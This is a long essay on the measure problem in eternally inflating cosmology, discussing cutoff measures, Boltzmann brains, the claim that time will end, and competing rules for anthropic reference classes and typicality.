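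According to *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues, 2010), general relativity and one sufficiently long-lived vacuum with positive energy are enough to produce eternal inflation. The accelerating expansion of our universe suggests that we may live in such a vacuum. Eternal inflation might also occur if quantum fluctuations kept pushing a slowly rolling field back uphill, but *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) finds no solid argument for this. Its objection does not affect the argument from long-lived vacua.

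The infinities affect more than cosmology. In an eternally inflating universe infinitely many people win the lottery and infinitely many lose, so it is unclear what it means to say that winning is unlikely. The natural definition of relative probability is

p₁ / p₂ = N₁ / N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of times two kinds of event occur. Both are infinite, so a cutoff has to make them finite first. Khoury and Wong (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation*, add that the definition is ambiguous even in a very large finite universe, because we could count bubbles, or the volume inside them, or something else.

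The answer depends on the choice of cutoff, however late the cutoff is, because the numbers grow exponentially and most of what we count is therefore recent. Suppose the number of bubbles doubles at every tick, half of them of type A and half of type B. Observers appear in type A one tick after the bubble forms, and in type B after eleven. Once both types have observers, the A bubbles with observers outnumber the B bubbles with observers by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. This ratio stays the same however long we wait, although every bubble of either type eventually has observers. If we instead counted each type at the same time after its first observers appeared, the ratio would be 1 to 1.

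### Four ways to cut off the count

Cosmologists have proposed dozens of measures. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, compare four of the best known.

The simplest counting method is the proper-time cutoff. We imagine many clocks that start together on some early surface and fall freely. We count everything that happens before the clocks read t, and then let t grow without limit. The volume of a region expanding at rate H grows by a factor of e^(3H) each second, so the fastest-expanding vacua dominate the count.

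The scale-factor cutoff measures time by expansion. A clock advances one unit with each e-fold of growth in the space around it, whether that takes a tiny fraction of a second or ten billion years. Every region then gains volume at the same rate per unit of this time, so the fast-expanding vacua lose their advantage. The definition has a practical gap inside galaxies, where space doesn't expand and the clocks would stop. Bousso and colleagues use the average expansion of the universe instead and describe attempts at a more careful repair as somewhat ad hoc.

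In the causal patch measure, we follow a single path through spacetime to its end and count only events that could have sent a signal to some point on it. This requires no common time, and because the region is finite, there is no limit to take. But the path has to start in some vacuum, so the results depend on how we weight the possible starting vacua. Linde and Noorbala use a related measure, the causal diamond. They take a finite region inside each vacuum the path visits and weight the vacuum by the entropy produced there, as a stand-in for the number of observers.

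The stationary measure, which Linde had proposed earlier, uses a separate clock for each kind of region. Each kind eventually multiplies at a steady rate, but different kinds reach that stage at different times. The measure starts each kind's clock when it reaches that stage and compares the kinds at equal clock readings.

Linde and Noorbala tested the four on a case where counting ought to be easy. In their model, a field starts at the top of a hill and is equally likely to fall left or right. It then rolls along a shelf, which drives inflation, and the shelf is longer on one side. In one version, a barrier traps the field at the top, so inflation is eternal. The other version has no barrier, and the universe is finite and eventually collapses, so one can count everything in it without a cutoff.

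Suppose the longer shelf gives ten more e-folds of inflation. In the finite version, that side has e^30 times the volume of the other, or about 10^13. In the eternal version, the scale-factor cutoff removes this advantage, because regions on the longer shelf finish inflating ten units of scale-factor time later, and by then the number of regions elsewhere has grown by the same e^30. A barrier that leaves the shelves unchanged therefore changes the odds by a factor of 10^13. Linde and Noorbala found such jumps for the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs and none for the stationary measure. The causal diamond avoided a jump only when the rolling stage was long enough. Linde and Noorbala grant that a jump need not be a fault. They have a point, because a finite collection and an infinite one may not be limits of each other in any useful sense.

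Different cutoffs still give very different answers. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) examines how much of an eternally inflating space would violate a conjectured limit, that inflation can never last long enough to stretch a ripple shorter than the Planck length beyond the horizon. Nearly all of it would if we count the volume that has finished inflating before a scale-factor cutoff, or if we fix the total volume that has finished inflating and let that total grow. If we keep only histories in which inflation ends everywhere, the fraction is tiny, because this rule discards the eternal histories.

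### The youngness paradox

Nobody can check a cutoff by looking at other bubbles, so cosmologists work out what a typical observer should see under each measure and reject any measure that gives an absurd result.

The proper-time cutoff conflicts badly with observation. The fastest-expanding vacuum sets its growth rate, and that vacuum may double in size in about the Planck time, roughly 10^-43 seconds. The number of new bubbles then grows by a factor of more than e^(10^43) every second, so for every universe that has reached our age before the cutoff, there are that many that are one second younger. Observers who appear a little earlier in their universe's history will therefore vastly outnumber those who appear later, however unlikely an early appearance is. Almost all observers should then live in extremely hot surroundings soon after their bubble formed, perhaps as products of chance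 fluctuations, which cosmologists call "Boltzmann babies". We live nearly 14 billion years after the Big Bang under a sky at 2.73 kelvin. This conflict, called the youngness paradox, firmly rules out the measure.

With the scale-factor cutoff, a delay of one e-fold reduces a universe's weight by a factor of only e^3, about 20. Linde and Noorbala point out that this cutoff only narrowly avoids the youngness paradox. It and the proper-time cutoff belong to a family in which regions gain volume by a factor of e^(3H^β) per unit of time, where β is 1 for proper time and 0 for the scale factor. The youngness paradox returns for any β above zero, while any β below zero creates the opposite problem, in which life exists mostly in cold, empty space. So β has to be zero with enormous precision. The argument that zero is obviously the special value would be more convincing if physicists had singled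 it out before they knew that the others failed.

### Boltzmann brains

Observers in cold, empty space would be Boltzmann brains, arrangements of matter that come together by chance, think for a moment, and fall apart. The idea goes back to Boltzmann's suggestion in the 1890s that our world might be a rare fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. Arthur Eddington noticed in 1931 that this suggestion is flawed because small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. If a fluctuation only has to contain a mathematical physicist, we should expect one surrounded by disorder rather than by a whole galaxy.

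The accelerating expansion revived the problem, because space with a positive cosmological constant has a tiny temperature even when it is empty, about 10^-33 electronvolts for ours. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that a working brain needs at least about 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, and that making one out of thermal radiation at that temperature lowers the entropy by about 10^66. The chance of one forming in any given place and second is therefore about e^(-10^66). A universe the size of ours that lasts about 10^18 seconds will have essentially no such brains. One that lasts e^(10^122) seconds, the time a system with our universe's maximum entropy takes to come back near its starting state, will have about e^(10^122), since 10^66 is negligible beside 10^122. By Carroll's generous limits, ordinary observers number between 10^11 and 10^124 in either universe.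 Whether such brains outnumber ordinary observers therefore depends almost entirely on how long the universe lasts, and hardly at all on the details of what counts as a brain. The problem arises even without a multiverse, in the standard model of our own universe, if the cosmological constant never changes.

In the landscape, the same competition takes place in every vacuum. For the proper-time, scale-factor and causal-diamond measures, Linde and Noorbala say that ordinary observers dominate, roughly, only if every vacuum decays faster than it makes Boltzmann brains. They worry that if each unexplored vacuum has a 50% chance of meeting this condition, the chance that all of them do is about 10^-30 for just 100 vacua. But this assumes that whether one vacuum meets the condition is independent of whether the others do. If some general feature of string theory makes all such vacua short-lived,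 as some physicists have conjectured, they would all meet it together.

Empty space might also make no brains at all, as Carroll argued with Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack. The vacuum state of an expanding empty space doesn't change with time, and they hold that nothing can happen in a state that doesn't change. A particle detector placed there would click, but empty space contains no detectors. Others define "happening" more loosely and say that events can occur even in an unchanging state. By that standard, as Carroll notes, brains would form in almost any universe, including a flat one at zero temperature. The argument also fails if the universe has only a finite number of distinct states, because then it never settles down completely.

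*Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (Shimon, 2025) proposes a simpler way to avoid the problem. We can describe space as expanding while particle masses stay fixed, or as static while masses grow, and no observation distinguishes the two descriptions. In the second, future brains would be increasingly heavy and hard to make, so Shimon concludes that ordinary observers outnumber them. But the number of brains that form is a count of events, which a change of units can't alter. If the two descriptions give different counts, either they aren't equivalent or one of the calculations is incomplete.

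### Can anyone believe a theory full of Boltzmann brains?

The usual objection to such a theory is that it implies we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, which we obviously aren't. Carroll thinks this is not quite right, because we have no evidence that we aren't random fluctuations. In a universe that fluctuates for long enough, almost all observers with exactly our experiences, such as seeing their arms, an office and the microwave background through a telescope, are fluctuations, and so are their surroundings. The same is true of almost all observers who remember looking again a second later and finding the background still there.

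Carroll's own objection is that accepting the theory undermines the reasons for believing it. If I conclude from the theory that I am probably a fluctuation, then my memories of physics lectures and telescope data are probably accidents, and they were my only reasons for accepting it. Carroll calls such a theory "cognitively unstable" because it can't be true and also justifiably believed. He recommends giving the whole cosmological model a prior probability of zero or very close to it. He won't keep the model and assume that we are among its few ordinary observers, because that assumption relies on a fact about our past that we can't check.

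Carroll admits that a theory we could never justifiably believe might still be true. His argument is therefore about what to believe, and it can't refute the theory in the way the sky's temperature refutes the proper-time cutoff. It may also prove too much, since Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, finds that being confident you are *not* a Boltzmann brain looks unstable as well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no reason to judge a model by how many Boltzmann brains it contains. It claims that the sceptical conclusion follows even in a universe without any, unless we begin with a bias towards orderly explanations, and that if we are entitled to that bias, Boltzmann brains add no further problem. I could accept this about scepticism in general and still think Carroll has identified a special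 defect, since most theories don't supply a physical reason to distrust the evidence for them.

The dispute is still open, and McQueen and Müller (2026) take opposite sides in their joint paper, *Realism about the external world*. One holds that there is an external physical world. The other thinks first-person states are fundamental, and that it is a category mistake to infer what will happen to an observer from objective facts about the universe alone. On the second view, even if everyone agreed on the number of brains, I could not infer from it how likely I am to be one.

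### Why a cutoff would make time end

Bousso and colleagues found a stranger consequence of every cutoff that simply discards part of spacetime by a geometric rule. Suppose observers are born as their watches show 1 o'clock and die just after they show 2. Any such cutoff includes some observers at 1 o'clock but excludes them at 2. If the population doubles every hour, these observers make up half of all those we count. Moving the cutoff later doesn't change this fraction, because the population keeps doubling. If the fractions are probabilities, a person who sees 1 o'clock has a 50% chance of reaching the end of time before 2.

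For our own universe the chances are lower. With the causal patch, the expected time left is 5.3 billion years, and there is a 50% chance that time ends within 3.7 billion years. With the scale-factor cutoff, the figures are about 5 billion and 3.3 billion years. With the proper-time cutoff, time should almost certainly end within the next second, an instance of the youngness paradox.

Bousso and colleagues dispute the objection that the cutoff is only a device for calculating and that nothing happens to the people it leaves out. They compare two finite civilisations, both growing exponentially. In one, births stop at some date and everybody alive then lives out a full life. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that date. A record that stops before the date looks the same for both, with some people who have seen 1 o'clock but not yet 2. Only the complete record shows whether any of them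 died early. In eternal inflation, the complete record is infinite and has no well-defined ratios, so we can't use it to show that the lives interrupted by the cutoff are an artefact.

A puzzle credited to Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin illustrates how a cutoff can imply that time ends. A fair coin decides whether you take a short nap or a long one. Suppose the number of sleepers grows fourfold during the long nap. Among people who wake before the cutoff, short nappers then outnumber long nappers by four to one, so on waking you should be 80% confident that your nap was short. Yet the coin was fair, and you seem to have learned nothing by waking. The 80% figure makes sense if some long nappers never wake because time ends first, since waking is then evidence of a short nap.

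This shows only that anyone who defines probability by a geometric cutoff should accept that time can end, not that we should define it that way. Bousso and colleagues list the assumptions a doubter could reject: that the universe is eternally inflating, that a purely geometric rule selects a finite part of it, and that probabilities are relative frequencies in that part. The geometric rule seems the weakest to me. A cutoff that bent around every living thing, interrupting nobody's life, would avoid the result, though nobody has a clear recipe for one. I find it easier to believe that we haven't found the right recipe than that a galaxy will stop existing when nothing in its own physics would cause it to.

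### What a measure gains by surviving

These tests differ in strength. The youngness paradox contradicts a measured temperature. Boltzmann brains leave no good reason to believe a theory. The end of time contradicts no observation, and under the causal patch measure nobody could observe it, because observers would reach the cutoff themselves before seeing anything else disappear. Some cosmologists will count it against a measure, and others, like Bousso and colleagues, will accept it.

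The tests apply to a cutoff and a landscape together. Whether a cutoff produces too many Boltzmann brains depends on how fast the vacua decay, so someone who favors the cutoff can blame the landscape for a failure. The proper-time cutoff is the exception, since it fails for almost any landscape with a fast-expanding vacuum.

A measure gains little support from surviving a comparison with what we already know. The stationary measure, for example, modifies the proper-time cutoff in order to avoid the youngness paradox, so we learn almost nothing from the fact that it does. To support one surviving measure over the others, we would need an observation that they predict differently. But Linde and Noorbala report that the causal diamond and the scale-factor cutoff give practically the same results under many assumptions about the starting vacuum. This agreement may be why *Eternal inflation near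 inflection points* (2025) says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, though it acknowledges that the problem isn't fully solved. It studies models in which every region ends up in the same vacuum, which makes the comparison easier. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) says instead that the main measures give widely varying predictions, and Janssen also calls the problem unsolved. Even if all the surviving measures agreed, we should expect some of that agreement, since they remain only because they fit what we already knew.

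Abandoning the count also weakens a common defense of inflation. As the previous section described, inflation looks extremely rare among possible histories. Cosmologists often reply that it needs to start only once, because an eternally inflating region soon takes up nearly all the volume. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* observes that this reply weights regions by volume. Anyone who rejects that weighting when its results are unwelcome has to give up the reply as well.

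### Replacing the count with a prior

Instead of counting universes, Khoury and Wong propose following a single path through spacetime, the one that leads to us, and treating its history as a random walk from vacuum to vacuum. Tunnelling rates determine the probability of each step. Some vacua are terminal, meaning that a path never leaves them. Because paths end in terminal vacua, the expected number of visits to each vacuum is finite, so no ratio of infinities arises.

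Suppose a vacuum H decays to A nine times in ten and to B one time in ten. A history that begins in H is nine times as likely to enter A as B, however many bubbles of each there are. Now suppose the history could instead have begun in another vacuum, G, whose odds are reversed. If G and H are equally probable starting points, the history is equally likely to enter A or B. If H has a probability of 99%, the history is about eight times as likely to enter A as B.

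The method needs a prior for the starting vacuum and another for the time that passed before our bubble formed. Khoury and Wong consider two candidates for the time prior. One is uniform, favouring no moment over another. They justify it by symmetry, because the equation for the random walk is the same at all times. A uniform prior over endless time has no finite total, but they can limit it and then remove the limit, and the answer doesn't depend on how they do this. The other prior grows in proportion to the volume of space, on the reasoning that more volume means more observers. Nearly all its weight falls at very late times, when the walk no longer depends on where it began and the most stable vacuum in the landscape dominates.

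They treat the two priors as hypotheses and ask which makes our observations more probable. Under the uniform prior, the probability of a vacuum that matches our data is roughly the share of such vacua in the landscape. They suggest this could be about 10^-120, if the size of the cosmological constant is the least likely feature of our universe. The volume-weighted prior gives a far smaller probability. The most stable vacuum can only be left by tunneling up to a higher energy, which is extremely improbable, and reaching a vacuum like ours would probably take further upward jumps. They estimate the probability at e^(-e^Q) at most, where Q is between about 10 and 100. Even with Q at 10, this is about 10^-9,600. The uniform prior also places us early in the history of the multiverse, long before Boltzmann brains become common.

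The comparison depends on a landscape that nobody has mapped. Khoury and Wong acknowledge that it could fail if the most stable vacuum happens to match our data, if an easy path leads from that vacuum to one that does, or if vacua like ours are hard to reach from wherever the walk began.

That last possibility is serious. They give every starting vacuum equal probability, which favours high energies because most vacua have them, and a random walk can reach our vacuum from there by moving down in energy. A theory of how the universe began could assign different probabilities. One candidate is the no-boundary proposal of James Hartle and Stephen Hawking, in which the universe has no initial edge in time. Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, give the standard result that this proposal favours creating a universe directly in our low-energy vacuum over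 creating one in a suitable high-energy vacuum by a factor of about e^(10^120). With a prior like that, the random walk would start at low energy, and the uniform-time hypothesis could lose its advantage. The no-boundary result is disputed. Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evaluation of the No-Boundary Proposal*, calculate that with proper normalisation the probability for any closed universe is nearly or exactly 1.

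Khoury and Wong present their method as a solution to the measure problem, but they also say that different approaches to the problem amount to different choices of priors. Their uniform prior gives the same probabilities as one part of the causal-diamond measure, and their volume-weighted prior reproduces an earlier measure that counts bubbles along a path. I think they have improved the problem without solving it. They replace the choice between two cutoffs with a choice between two stated assumptions about our own history, and data could favour one of them if we knew the landscape well enough. The uniform spread over starting vacua still comes from the principle of indifference. The method also doesn't settle whether a larger volume should get more weight because it contains more observers, which is a version of the dispute about the reference class.

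### Conditioning a quantum state

Nomura and Ugajin also avoid counting. They start from the quantum state of a whole closed universe, keep only the part that matches what an observer has already measured, and calculate the relative probabilities of the possible next results by the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics. The calculation doesn't use volume, so younger universes aren't more probable just because there are more of them, and the youngness paradox doesn't arise.

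The starting point also causes trouble here, because the no-boundary contribution makes empty universes in our vacuum more probable than ones with a cosmic history like ours by the factor of e^(10^120). If Boltzmann brains form in those empty universes, they far outweigh all other observers. Nomura and Ugajin therefore have to assume that no brains form in empty space, the claim that Carroll and his colleagues defended. They also have to assume that a universe can't begin directly in its slow-rolling phase of inflation, because otherwise space should be much more curved than it is. Both assumptions are about how quantum gravity behaves, and a completed theory could show either to be false.

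## Which observers belong in the reference class

Khoury and Wong left open whether a universe deserves more weight because it contains more observers. In 1995, Vilenkin, in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, argued that it does, and introduced the principle of mediocrity to say how much. He suggested that we think of ourselves as a civilisation picked at random from all the civilisations in all the universes. In lectures under the same title, Vilenkin wrote the rule as

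P_α = w_α N_α / C

where α stands for a set of values of the constants, w_α is the probability that a universe forms with those values, N_α is the average number of civilisations in such a universe over its whole history, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 99% of universes produce one civilisation each and the other 1% produce a thousand. The products are 0.99 and 10, so we should be about 91% confident that we live in one of the rare, crowded universes.

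The rule changes what counts as natural. Inflation needs a field whose potential energy is very flat, which many physicists thought contrived. But a flatter potential makes inflation last longer, so the universe grows bigger and has more civilisations. Vilenkin therefore thought we should ask why the potential isn't even flatter. A potential that flat would make ripples too weak to form galaxies, so he predicted that something else, such as defects left over from the cooling of the early universe, had seeded them. This prediction did badly, because observations have confirmed the ripples that inflation itself produces (Vilenkin 2011, *The Principle of Mediocrity*).

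Eternal inflation makes N_α infinite, so the results depend on a cutoff. In his lectures, Vilenkin found that with one cutoff, one kind of universe could get infinitely more weight than another just because slightly more of its space kept inflating. This held even if the constants of the favoured kind left so little ordinary matter that life could arise only through an enormous chance fluctuation. Almost all civilisations would then live in universes where life is extremely unlikely to arise.

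### Universes, civilisations, observers and observations

Vilenkin admitted that counting civilisations is "somewhat arbitrary", since one could also weight each civilisation by its lifetime or its population. Others count individual observers or observations. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a multiverse has 90 universes of kind A and 10 of kind B. Each A universe has 10 civilisations of a billion people, and each person makes 100 observations. Each B universe has 30 civilisations of 20 billion people, and each person makes 10 observations.

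| What we count | Kind A | Kind B | Share in kind A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universes | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Civilisations | 900 | 300 | 75% |
| Observers | 900 billion | 6,000 billion | 13% |
| Observations | 90,000 billion | 60,000 billion | 60% |

All four rows describe the same multiverse, and nothing in its physics determines which row gives the chance that we live in a universe of kind A.

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, argue that two of these answers can be right for different people. In their example, half of all civilisations are large and half are small, and nobody knows the size of their own. Each civilisation has one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal its size. Say the large ones have 9 billion citizens and the small ones 1 billion. An astronomer should assign a 50% chance to being in a large civilisation,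 because half of all astronomers are, while an ordinary citizen should assign 90%, because 90% of citizens are.

The two seem to share the same information, but the astronomer also knows that she is the astronomer. Garriga and Vilenkin call knowledge of who or where one is indexical information. They say the astronomer should advise the citizens to bet at 90% while she bets at 50%, since that advice makes the most citizens right. The difference between civilisations and individuals matters only when people don't know how big their civilisation is and the result of the measurement depends on its size, which Garriga and Vilenkin think is unlikely in practice.

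It is harder to decide who counts as an observer at all. Garriga and Vilenkin mention the question of whether to include chimpanzees. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which concerns the search for life elsewhere, lists several candidate classes, including all observers that could exist, all that exist now and all intelligent ones. It notes that these can lead to substantially different conclusions about how common life is. Some classes are clearly useless, such as compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kilograms. We know that humans aren't typical of that class, because most of its members are things like rocks.

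### Humans and Jovians

That example of the compact objects comes from Hartle and Srednicki's *Are We Typical?* (2007), as does the case of the intelligent creatures on Jupiter. Suppose Jupiter has 10^12 intelligent inhabitants (Carroll's figure) under one theory and none under another. We have no reason to prefer either theory, so each starts with a probability of 50%. Earth had about 6.57 billion people when Hartle and Srednicki wrote.

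We can reason as if each of us were a random draw from the intelligent beings in the solar system. If Jupiter is empty, the draw is certain to be human. If Jupiter is inhabited, the chance of drawing a human is 6.57 billion divided by about 1,007 billion, or 0.65%. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the theory with Jovians falls from 50% to about 0.65%, so we would have nearly ruled out life on Jupiter without looking at it.

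Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. The factor of 0.65% would be correct if somebody had drawn one being at random from the solar system and reported that it was human, but nobody has. Hartle and Srednicki point out that they are both human. If noticing this were like a random draw, we should multiply by 0.65% twice, which would make the Jovian theory about 23,000 times less likely than its rival. That is plainly wrong, because whether one author is human isn't independent of whether the other is.

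In their view, the data are simply that there are H* = 6.57 billion humans, and the number of Jovians, J, is unknown. The likelihood, the probability that a theory T gives to the data, is then

P(D | T) = Σ P(H*, J | T), summed over every possible number J of Jovians

This is the probability that the theory gives to there being 6.57 billion humans, regardless of what it predicts about Jupiter. If the two theories predict the number of humans equally well, each stays at 50%. Hartle and Srednicki allow anyone who prefers theories in which we are typical to give those theories a higher prior, as long as they say so, but regard this as a personal preference unsupported by data. They quote Christiaan Huygens, who argued in 1698 that the other planets probably had inhabitants, and a liquid that served them as water serves us, because the Earth should resemble its neighbours.

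Vilenkin is surprised that anyone doubts the principle of mediocrity, because following it wins bets. Suppose the organisers of a meeting put a white or black hat on everyone and remove the mirrors, and you see that 80% of the people around you have white hats. If everyone bets that their own hat is white, 80% of them win, but if everyone bets by tossing a coin, only about half do. If you are a woman and notice that most women have black hats, you should narrow your reference class to women and bet on black.

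The argument is sound, but in this example everybody can see the other hats. The solar system case is more like seeing your own white hat and wondering whether a second room holds a thousand people in black hats. Knowing how to guess your place in a known crowd doesn't tell you how to infer that there are people you can't see.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, tries to extend reasoning about typical humans to observers on other planets. He first asks readers to compare their blood type, country and other traits with the world population, and expects most to find that they belong to common groups. He concludes that someone who forgot which country she was born in should weight the countries by population. The same would apply to planets that humans had colonised, and he sees no reason why it wouldn't also apply if the people on those planets had evolved separately.

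He also argues that nobody can avoid the issue by staying neutral. Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, is roughly the median country by population. The median person, with as many people living in larger countries as in smaller ones, lives in Pakistan, which had 192 million. About 48% of humanity lives in countries between these two in size. So unless all countries are the same size, you can't be equally likely to live in a country larger or smaller than the median country and also equally likely to live in one larger or smaller than the median person's country.

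This is good advice for someone who knows that the groups exist and wonders which one she belongs to. In the Jovian case, we know which group we belong to and want to know whether another group exists. Simpson moves from countries to colonies to independently evolved species without addressing this second problem.

Simpson also thinks that having many possible reference classes does no harm. He was born at about 56 degrees north. The number of people born south of him gives a reasonable estimate of how many were born north of him, whether he counts everyone in the world, Europeans, Scots or babies in the same hospital. These estimates don't conflict because each is about the size of a different class. But cosmologists use reference classes to predict something that all the classes share, such as the value of a constant in our universe. The four probabilities in the table above conflict because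 they are for the same fact.

### Must the probabilities of all observations add up to one?

Within a few months, Don Page replied to Hartle and Srednicki in *Typicality Defended* (2007). He accepts that no physical process selected us and that a theory can be true even if it makes us untypical, but he objects that their likelihoods break a basic rule of probability. If a theory lists all the things we might observe, and we observe exactly one of them, their probabilities should add up to 1.

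Page considers a universe in which one region has an observer who sees result 1 and 999 regions each have an observer who sees result 2. Hartle and Srednicki ask how probable it is that someone sees each result. That probability is 1 for both results, so the two add up to 2 even though no observer sees both. Page would instead give result 1 a probability of 0.001 and result 2 a probability of 0.999, because he weights every region equally.

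His main worry is that otherwise we could not use observations to choose among theories of a very large universe. In a large enough universe, almost anything that can happen happens somewhere, so by Hartle and Srednicki's rule every theory of such a universe predicts our data with near certainty. The theory that everything possible exists would predict any observation with certainty. If we instead require the probabilities to add up to 1 and share them equally among infinitely many possible observations, that theory gives each one a probability of zero and fails.

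Page answers the charge of a fallacy by comparing observers to measurement outcomes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In that interpretation, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, and nothing selects one branch. Physicists still calculate as if one branch were selected, and their predictions are correct. Page sees no reason not to treat observers the same way. A critic can answer that physicists have tested the weights of quantum outcomes by repeating experiments, while nobody has tested the weights Page gives to observers.

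Page weighs typicality against simplicity. In the theory that makes us most typical, our own observations are the only ones that exist, but the theory has to specify them in full detail. In one of his examples, all possible observations are listed from simplest to most complicated, and ours is number one million. A theory that spreads its probability smoothly over roughly the first million gives our observation a chance of only about one in four million, but it is very short to state. A theory that picks out our exact observation takes about 20 binary digits to specify. If the prior falls off as the square of a theory's place in a list of theories ordered by complexity, the simpler theory ends up hundreds of times as probable.

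Page's rule is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which observers to count. The probabilities 0.001 and 0.999 add up to 1, but so do 0.5 and 0.5. He gets the first pair by giving every region equal weight, which is an extra assumption. He also notes that an "observation" could be an individual's conscious perception, the combined data of a whole scientific community, or the complete state of a planet. He prefers conscious perceptions. If Earth and Jupiter are both inhabited, counting planets would give us a one in two chance of finding ourselves on Earth. The probability of the Jovian theory would then fall from 50% to 33%, compared with 0.65% if we count individuals.

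### Observers with exactly our information

Garriga and Vilenkin think we can define the ideal reference class precisely. It consists of all observers who have exactly the same information as we do, down to the names of their dogs. In an eternally inflating universe there are infinitely many such observers, and none of them can tell which one they are, so it makes sense to give them all equal weight. When they do an experiment, the class splits into groups that see different results. The probability of a result is the fraction of the class that ends up in its group. (Taking a fraction of an infinite class requires a cutoff, and Garriga and Vilenkin leave that problem aside.)

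This is the best justified of the classes considered so far, because its members have no information that could distinguish them. But nobody can calculate with it, so physicists choose a few relevant facts and let the rest vary. To predict the total mass of the three kinds of neutrino, for example, Garriga and Vilenkin would count all human-like observers who have measured the same values as we have for every other constant. They admit that this leaves out relevant information, such as the number of galaxy clusters, which depends on the neutrino masses. They reply that, without better information, more observers will be right than wrong if they all treat themselves as typical of the wider class.

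They also point out that physicists assume typicality all the time. An experimenter who reports a result as x ± δx treats the data as a random sample from a bell curve. If she allowed that her sample might be wildly untypical, she would learn nothing from the measurement. This is true, but she has a physical model of how her errors arise, and she can repeat the measurement. Lee Smolin argues in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* that we have nothing comparable for civilisations, because we know nothing reliable about the conditions that produce them. He calls the principle of mediocrity "too ambiguous to be useful". He adds that it must be more secure than the rest of the theory, because otherwise a failed prediction may show only that the principle is unreliable.

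Others see the principle as a modest step. *Open universes, inflation, and the anthropic principle* presents it as extending the Copernican principle, which holds that our position in space isn't special, to the values we measure for cosmological quantities.

The ideal class is designed for predicting the next result, given a theory, and can't be used on its own to choose between theories based on what we already know. Jovians don't belong to our ideal class, because they know they live on Jupiter. Garriga and Vilenkin need another assumption to determine whether our being human counts against the theory that Jovians exist.

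### Giving more weight to theories with more observers

Under the self-indication assumption, which Dennis Dieks introduced, we should think a theory more probable in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, other things being equal. Garriga and Vilenkin show how this works in the Jovian case with a person, K, who learns about himself in two steps.

1. K knows only that he is an intelligent being in the solar system. The theory with Jovians contains about 153 times as many such beings as the theory without them, so his confidence in it rises from 50% to 99.35%.
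2. K looks out of the window and finds that he is on Earth. The theory with Jovians gave this a chance of only 0.65%, and the theory without them made it certain. The odds in favour of the Jovian theory, which had risen to 153 to 1, fall by the same factor of 153 and are even again, so his confidence returns to 50%.

K treated himself as typical throughout, yet he learned nothing about Jupiter from discovering that he is human, which is the result Hartle and Srednicki wanted.

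Under the self-indication assumption, we multiply a theory's prior by its total number of observers and its likelihood by the share of those observers who are like us. The product of these two factors is the number of observers like us. This number is the same whether we count only humans, all intelligent beings in the solar system, or every animal on both planets, as long as we use the same class in both steps and the class includes us. So we don't need to settle on a particular reference class for this purpose.

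The problem with this assumption is that it favours theories with more observers like us. Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories fit all our data equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many people like us as the other. Physicists are about to do an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory that predicts more people is already a trillion times as probable. Most people find this absurd, and Garriga and Vilenkin call the assumption "somewhat controversial".

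Whether it is absurd seems to depend on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the 50% chance of Jovians is a physical chance, so that in a large universe half of all solar systems like ours have Jovians. Systems with and without Jovians have about the same number of humans, so half of all humans live near Jovians. A human who bet as if the chance were 0.65% or 99.35% would lose money. But a being who didn't know its own species would be right to bet at 99.35%, because that is the share of all such beings who live in systems with Jovians. Vilenkin's betting argument about hats therefore supports both of K's steps.

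Counting winners across solar systems gives no guidance if the 50% expresses doubt about a law of nature that holds everywhere, so that either every Jupiter has inhabitants or none does. There is then no mix of inhabited and uninhabited Jupiters to count, and the frequency of winners depends on which law is true. The theories in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment are like this, as are rival theories of the whole universe. For such theories, whether to favour larger populations remains a choice about priors.

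### Red and blue cycles

Hartle and Srednicki use a simple model to show what their own likelihood implies. A universe goes through N cycles, each either red or blue, which could stand for two possible temperatures of the microwave background. An observer exists in each cycle with the same probability, p, whatever its colour. Under one theory all the cycles are red, and under the other only some are. We observe that our own cycle is red.

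Hartle and Srednicki hold that our data are only that at least one observer sees red. If a theory has r red cycles, the probability that none of them contains an observer is (1 − p)^r, so the likelihood is

P(we see red | T) = 1 − (1 − p)^r

Take ten cycles, with either all of them red or only two, and give the two theories equal priors.

| Chance of an observer in each cycle | Likelihood if all ten are red | Likelihood if two are red | Resulting probability of "all red" |
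|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 75% | 57% |

If observers are rare, seeing red is good evidence that every cycle is red, because that theory has five times as many red cycles as its rival and so makes it nearly five times as likely that anyone sees red. If observers are common, seeing red is only weak evidence, because someone would probably see red under either theory.

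Someone who treats us as a random draw from all observers would instead multiply by the fraction of cycles that are red. That fraction is 1 for "all red" and 0.2 for the other theory, so the probability of "all red" is 83% whatever p is. The two methods give the same probability only when observers are so rare that there is probably at most one.

The two rules give very different results in a large universe. Suppose there are a million cycles, of which the second theory makes only a thousand red, and p is 0.01. Hartle and Srednicki's likelihood is then almost exactly 1 for both theories, so each stays at 50%. Treating us as a random draw from all observers would favour the "all red" theory by a thousand to one. Hartle and Srednicki accept that their rule leaves the theories tied, but Page finds this intolerable. If a theory predicted that 99.9% of all observers see blue, most scientists would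 count seeing red against it, just as they would count a laboratory result against a theory that made it very unlikely.

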